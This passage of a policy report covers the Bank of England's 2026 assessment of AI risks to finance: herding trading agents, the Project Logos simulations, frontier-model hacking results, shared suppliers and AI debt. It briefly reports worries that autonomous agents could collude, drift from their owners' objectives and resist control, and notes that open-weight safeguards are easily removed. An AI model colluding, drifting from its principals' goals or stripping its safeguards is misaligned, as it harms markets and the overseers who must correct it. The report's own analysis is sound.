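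Breeden agreed that stress testing was valuable but did not commit the Bank to the tests the Committee had asked for. The Bank was instead analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, and would use these to inform its broader stress tests. It was also adding AI to its cyber and operational tests, and working with other countries' authorities to simulate herding by AI agents. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers and was still gathering evidence. Breeden wrote that the FPC would keep monitoring progress, but did not say whether it would make a formal recommendation.

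### Simulating a market of agents

The simulations became Project Logos, which the Bank is running with Germany's Bundesbank and the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. According to the BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project places language models in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compares their choices with those of simple rule-based programs. Researchers will observe how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, they will also examine amplification under stress and test ways of changing the agents' behaviour.

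The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026, and no results had appeared by early December. The results should help to show whether sharing a language model leads managers to hold the same assets. They may show less about Hall's other concerns, because the project's published aims do not mention collusion, and programs like Flo would learn by trading repeatedly against one another. The results will also depend on how realistic the rest of the simulated market is.

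In *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June, Breeden (2026) went further than in her letter. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents might respond alike to the same prompt, or their objectives might drift away from what their owners or the public wanted. She suggested that whole markets might need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches in case faulty models caused a meltdown, and raised the possibility of building public policy goals into agents' objectives.

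Her letter had said that the Bank was keeping its technology-agnostic approach under review. In Sintra she said this approach might not be enough, because the existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and a person could not realistically check everything agents do. She took payments as an example. Shoppers mostly used agents for recommendations and paid for the goods themselves, but technology and payment companies were working to automate payment too. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday may be authorising several payments at once, and it is unclear who should bear the loss if one is mistaken or fraudulent. The Treasury planned to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

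### The FPC's view in November 2026

By November the FPC had extended its analysis from trading to deposits. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that widespread use of AI agents could make deposits and investments move faster, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond. This could happen even if every agent worked as intended. Suppose a million savers at one bank ask their agents to keep their money in the best safe account. If a worrying rumour about the bank spreads, all the agents might move the money on the same afternoon, but the bank has lent much of it out for years and cannot get it back in a day. Banks also use deposits to fund loans, so herding by savers' agents could reduce lending even if the banks' own models had no flaws.

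Some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts, which slows such movements but also limits what customers can do with their own money. Firms that allow access will need to establish which agent started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. The FPC considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited so far, and called for safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority and independence.

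The FPC had also grown more concerned about control. In the Bank of England's November report, it said that recent incidents had further illustrated how difficult it is to align and control AI agents, both individually and in groups. Two weeks earlier, Hall had warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

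International standards have so far concentrated on individual firms. The Bank contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally and is chaired by the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey. According to Business Quarter, the practices cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. These would help a fund control its own agent, but the fund would not learn from them that nine other funds hold the same bonds.

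The Treasury Committee's charge was therefore unfair to the Bank's research but fairly accurate about its policy on markets. The Bank had identified the main dangers before the Committee reported, and it has since begun to study them experimentally. But it has mostly observed and analysed, and its reply did not promise the test of firms that the Committee wanted. There is a reasonable case for holding back. The 2026 survey found few firms using or planning to use agents to execute trades, and a firm cannot say much about how an agent it does not own would behave in a crash. Rules written now might also not suit the technology that firms end up using.

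The case for moving sooner rests on the FPC's judgement that the risks could grow rapidly. A survey every two years could miss a fast change, and a market-wide exercise takes time to design. The Bank could prepare the exercise now and announce what would trigger it, such as a certain share of trading firms letting agents execute trades within set rules.

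## Cyber attacks, shared suppliers and the debt that funds AI

In April 2025 the FPC considered AI's overall effect on cyber risk uncertain, because the same tools could help criminals break into financial firms and help the firms keep them out. A year later the Bank was much more worried. When Anthropic launched its Mythos model in April 2026, Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, warned that the company might have managed to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", Reuters reported. Two of the six chapters in the Bank's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* were about AI. One covered frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the other covered how AI is financed.

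### What the tests showed

Much of the evidence came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models. In mid-2024 the best models could complete only short, self-contained hacking tasks. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out multi-stage attacks in AISI's controlled tests, doing work that would take skilled professionals days. GPT-5.5 finished one difficult exercise in under 11 minutes, compared with about 12 hours for a human expert. Recent models were also the first to complete both of AISI's harder simulations of attacks on small company networks.

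In a letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee (Bank of England, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*), Bailey linked this progress to more general skills. A model that can write code, use tools, recover from its errors and keep working through a long task is also better at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

AISI's simulated networks had nobody defending them, so the results did not show that a model could attack a well-defended bank reliably and undetected. The FPC acknowledged this in July but warned firms not to rely on it, because the missing skills were closely related to those that were improving fast. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) for November, AI capabilities had grown further since July, especially in agents and open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models publish their parameters, so anyone with enough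 computing power can run and alter the models.

Companies were also using the new models to find flaws in software so that they could fix them. By 22 May Anthropic had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Someone still has to check the rest, some of which may be false alarms. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks usually announces fewer than five vulnerabilities a month, but in May it announced 26.

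### Attackers, defenders and patches

The FPC said that whether attackers or defenders gained more would depend on how much further the models improve, how soon attackers get hold of them, and how quickly firms learn to find and fix their own flaws.

In July the developers of the best models kept the parameters secret. They either allowed only trusted users access or added safeguards against misuse, and heavy use was expensive. But attackers can get round safeguards or steal a model, and prices have been falling. AISI's evidence suggested that open-weight models might be only four to eight months behind and that their safeguards were often easy to remove. Because open-weight models are cheaper to run, they could become a practical danger even before they catch up. The FPC therefore expected restrictions on access to give defenders some time, but not to prevent misuse indefinitely.

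Attackers also have an advantage because they need only one flaw that a firm has overlooked, while the firm has to deal with all of them. *A Mythos moment?* (2026), a BIS bulletin, likewise concluded that the costs may favour attackers. It recommended that organisations quickly adopt frontier models to review their own code.

When a bank finds a flaw, its staff must check that it is real, judge how serious it is, find every system that contains it, write or obtain a patch, test the patch and install it without interrupting customers' payments. Old technology and software from outside suppliers slow this work. If staff rush the testing, or patch one system without changing another that depends on it, the patch itself can cause an outage.

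The FPC expected much faster and more frequent patching, and more errors as a result, whether attackers or defenders came out ahead. Suppose no attack on a bank succeeds, but it installs 100 patches a month and one in 500 causes an outage. It will have an outage about every five months. If it has to install 1,000 patches a month, it will have two outages a month. If it also cuts back on testing, so that one patch in 250 causes an outage, it will have four a month.

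### Three scenarios

In the FPC's best case, AI's offensive abilities don't improve or spread rapidly, and defenders adapt in time. The backlog of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to patch constantly and suffer some outages, and they may come to depend on a handful of AI companies for their defence.

In a less favourable scenario, models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets on their own. The largest firms cope, but some of their smaller suppliers do not, and disruption spreads through the companies and software that many firms rely on. A supplier could also disrupt its customers by shutting down as a precaution. Disruption could also spread to finance from the energy and telecoms industries.

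In the worst case, models improve rapidly, attackers gain access to them quickly and firms adapt too slowly. The backlog of unfixed flaws grows sharply, and attackers can exploit the same flaw at several firms at once. Firms may have to install emergency patches before testing them, while suppliers struggle to help all their clients at the same time. Disruption could spread through payments, trading and settlement, and people could lose confidence in the financial system if nobody could tell how bad the damage was.

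The FPC did not say which scenario was most likely. The best case looks less likely after its November assessment, because AI capabilities and open-weight models have both advanced. It is harder to tell from outside how quickly firms are adapting.

### What firms and regulators should do

The Bank, the Treasury and the FCA had already issued a joint statement in May 2026 on how firms should prepare. They said boards should understand the risks from frontier AI and take them into account in their spending, including the risk from old systems that suppliers no longer support. Firms should be able to fix more flaws, faster, know what outside software they use, restrict access to their networks and recover quickly from an attack. Firms should also consider automated defences that can keep up with AI-driven attacks. The FPC strongly endorsed this advice, which applied the existing rules on operational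 resilience to the new threat.

In July the FPC asked whether the current standard of recovery was high enough. The most important systems might need a way to be rebuilt from scratch in an isolated environment, or a stand-in facility to provide a minimum service. Smaller firms often lack the money and staff for such work, so the FPC saw a stronger case for shared tools and defences.

By November the Bank had set up a forum where systemically important firms with access to frontier models share what they learn. With the PRA and the FCA, it had begun consulting on new expectations for how firms manage cyber risk. It was also working with industry to work out which payment and market activities must continue after a severe disruption, and whether firms could keep them going together. This joint planning is a useful addition to the supervision of individual firms, because a bank that has recovered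 still cannot pay another bank whose systems are down.

The FPC also noted that payment systems need predictable results, which AI agents do not always give. It took progress in AI as a warning that quantum computers, which could break widely used encryption, might also arrive sooner than expected. In November it added that frontier AI might itself find weaknesses in cryptography. It wanted the most systemically important firms to move to quantum-resistant encryption ahead of the national timetable, which runs to 2035.

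### When a shared supplier fails

A shared supplier can cause widespread damage without any cyber attack. In July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company, sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows computers. The fault crashed whole computers because the software runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines failed, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but the failures disrupted airlines, hospitals, broadcasters and banks around the world. Although CrowdStrike withdrew the update in just over an hour, staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

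In November 2026 the FPC cited recent outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as further examples of how trouble at one supplier can affect many firms at once.

The UK addresses the risks from shared suppliers mainly through its critical third party regime. Parliament created the powers in 2023 and the regulators' detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but the rules apply to a supplier only once the Treasury designates it. The Treasury generally acts on recommendations from the Bank, the PRA and the FCA, which then oversee the supplier jointly, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026).

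Designated suppliers must follow six fundamental rules, similar to the high-level principles for financial firms, according to Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations 'bring UK critical third parties regime to life'*. They must also test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, Tech Monitor reports. The regulators can demand information from these suppliers, make rules for them and enforce those rules. Banks and insurers remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

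The Treasury made no designations for the first 18 months. *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) announced the first four, which covered the British or European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, effective from 13 July. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November. These companies supply financial firms with services such as investment software, market data and payments technology.

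The Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. The Treasury has now designated the largest cloud companies, but no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to AI models, but oversight covers only their systemic services to finance, and the Treasury did not say in its announcement whether these include AI.

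Further designations would not remove every risk from frontier AI. In November the FPC said the regime would only partly address some of them. The regime's rules are mainly about keeping services running, so they would help less if an AI model ran without interruption but gave every bank the same bad answer. They also cannot stop a criminal from using an open-weight model.

The regime also does not fully cover the FPC's middle scenario, in which trouble spreads through smaller shared suppliers. The government expects to designate only a small number of companies, and CrowdStrike is not among the nine designated so far. From 18 March 2027, new reporting requirements will show regulators more about which suppliers firms depend on. This should help them find small companies whose failure would affect many firms.

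### Shares and borrowing

All four cloud companies designated in July belong to groups that are spending enormous sums on AI data centres. These groups and Meta are known as hyperscalers. The regulators oversee the resilience of the four companies' services to British finance, but not how the groups fund their data centres.

Share prices are the most visible part of the risk. In July AI companies made up around half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The index accounts for around half the value of the world's shares, so American AI companies alone made up roughly a quarter of the world total. Hedge funds had also borrowed more to buy shares, with their balances at the banks that finance them up by about 40% in a year.

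High prices might be justified if AI earns as much as investors expect. For that to happen, companies must get enough chips and electricity, customers must find AI reliable and affordable, and lenders must keep lending. The FPC did not claim to know whether prices were too high, but it worried that one disappointment could affect many companies at once, because they depend on one another's spending.

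Circular deals add to this dependence. For example, a chipmaker might invest $10bn in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10bn of sales, although no outside customer has yet paid for any AI. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

The hyperscalers used to pay for most of their investment from profits, but now they borrow heavily. In December 2025 analysts expected them to invest less than $600bn in 2028, but by July 2026 they expected over $1tn. The five companies owed only 3% of outstanding US investment-grade corporate debt, the safer kind, at the end of 2025, but they had issued more than 15% of the new debt by early May. Excluding refinancing, AI companies also accounted for 41% of new US high-yield debt, which is riskier.

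Some borrowing does not appear directly on the hyperscalers' balance sheets. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a common arrangement in which investors set up a separate company to build a data centre, and that company borrows the money. The hyperscaler usually owns a minority stake and signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity. It may also guarantee some of the payments. The hyperscaler has large obligations even though another company owes the debt, and a bank that lends to several such companies may be relying on the same hyperscaler for the repayments on all those loans.

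Much of the debt lasts more than ten years, but a data centre can go out of date sooner if it cannot support the latest chips. So far most of it has paid for buildings and facilities, but companies may need more than $2tn for chips over five years, according to a JP Morgan estimate cited in the report. Nobody knows how long the chips will remain valuable. Shortages have kept older ones in demand, but better chips could quickly make them obsolete.

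### A 45% fall in American shares

Bank staff studied what would happen in the UK if investors sharply lowered their expectations of AI's productivity and profits. In their scenario, American shares fall by 45% over six quarters and the dollar weakens persistently. Corporate credit spreads, the extra interest companies pay compared with a safe borrower, rise by 3.5 percentage points. For a company borrowing £100m, that would add £3.5m a year to its interest bill.

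UK GDP falls by 2.2 percentage points. Higher credit spreads account for about half of the effect and falling share prices for about 36%. British share indices contain relatively few AI companies, so most of the harm comes through the cost and availability of finance.

The Bank judged that UK banks could bear this because they had proved resilient in its 2024 and 2025 stress tests, which covered economic damage at least as severe. The comparison is reassuring about ordinary loans to households and companies, but less informative about a bank with unusually large exposures to AI companies or data centres. Such a bank could lose much more than one would expect from the fall in GDP.

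The scenario also left out what may be the most dangerous complication, disruption in the markets for American and British government bonds. Government debt rose relative to GDP, but these markets continued to work well. Investors currently expect AI to raise growth and so make government debts easier to bear. If they stopped expecting this, they might sell government bonds as well as shares, while hedge funds with losses on shares were also selling bonds to repay their borrowing. The Bank acknowledged that the consequences could then be more serious.

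The chapter also did not consider wider economic effects such as job losses caused by AI, which the Bank left for later work. The FPC noted that a cyber attack could coincide with other financial stress. It thought the risk from AI debt had been limited partly because the amount outstanding was modest at the start of 2026, but that amount was growing fast.

### November 2026

By November the FPC was more concerned about how AI debt connects different parts of the financial system. Bailey had warned earlier that month that investors might overestimate AI's returns, profits might arrive late, or the public might lose trust in the technology, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also said AI investment was helping the British economy hold up better than expected.

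The Bank expected the hyperscalers to issue more than $305bn of bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and around 8% of the world's investment-grade corporate issuance. The AI industry, including chipmakers and data centre operators, was borrowing more than the British government, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank estimated the hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at more than $4tn.

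In July the Bank found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. In November it said AI investment might be pushing up real interest rates around the world, which would make borrowing more expensive for governments, households and other companies.

AI shares fell sharply after the American midterm elections, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by selling to reduce their borrowing. Interest costs rose for some weaker AI companies. This had little effect on other markets, but a larger fall could force funds to sell government bonds too. The FPC warned that complex and circular deals made it harder to see who would bear the losses.

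The FPC took no measures aimed specifically at AI debt. It kept the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in normal times and can use in a crisis, at 2%. At the same meeting it completed a review that will lower major banks' main capital requirements by about half a percentage point of their risk-weighted assets, while warning that much deeper cuts would endanger stability. The changes should help banks lend more to British households and companies, but banks will also have somewhat less required capital to absorb losses on AI debt if those losses prove larger than the Bank expects.
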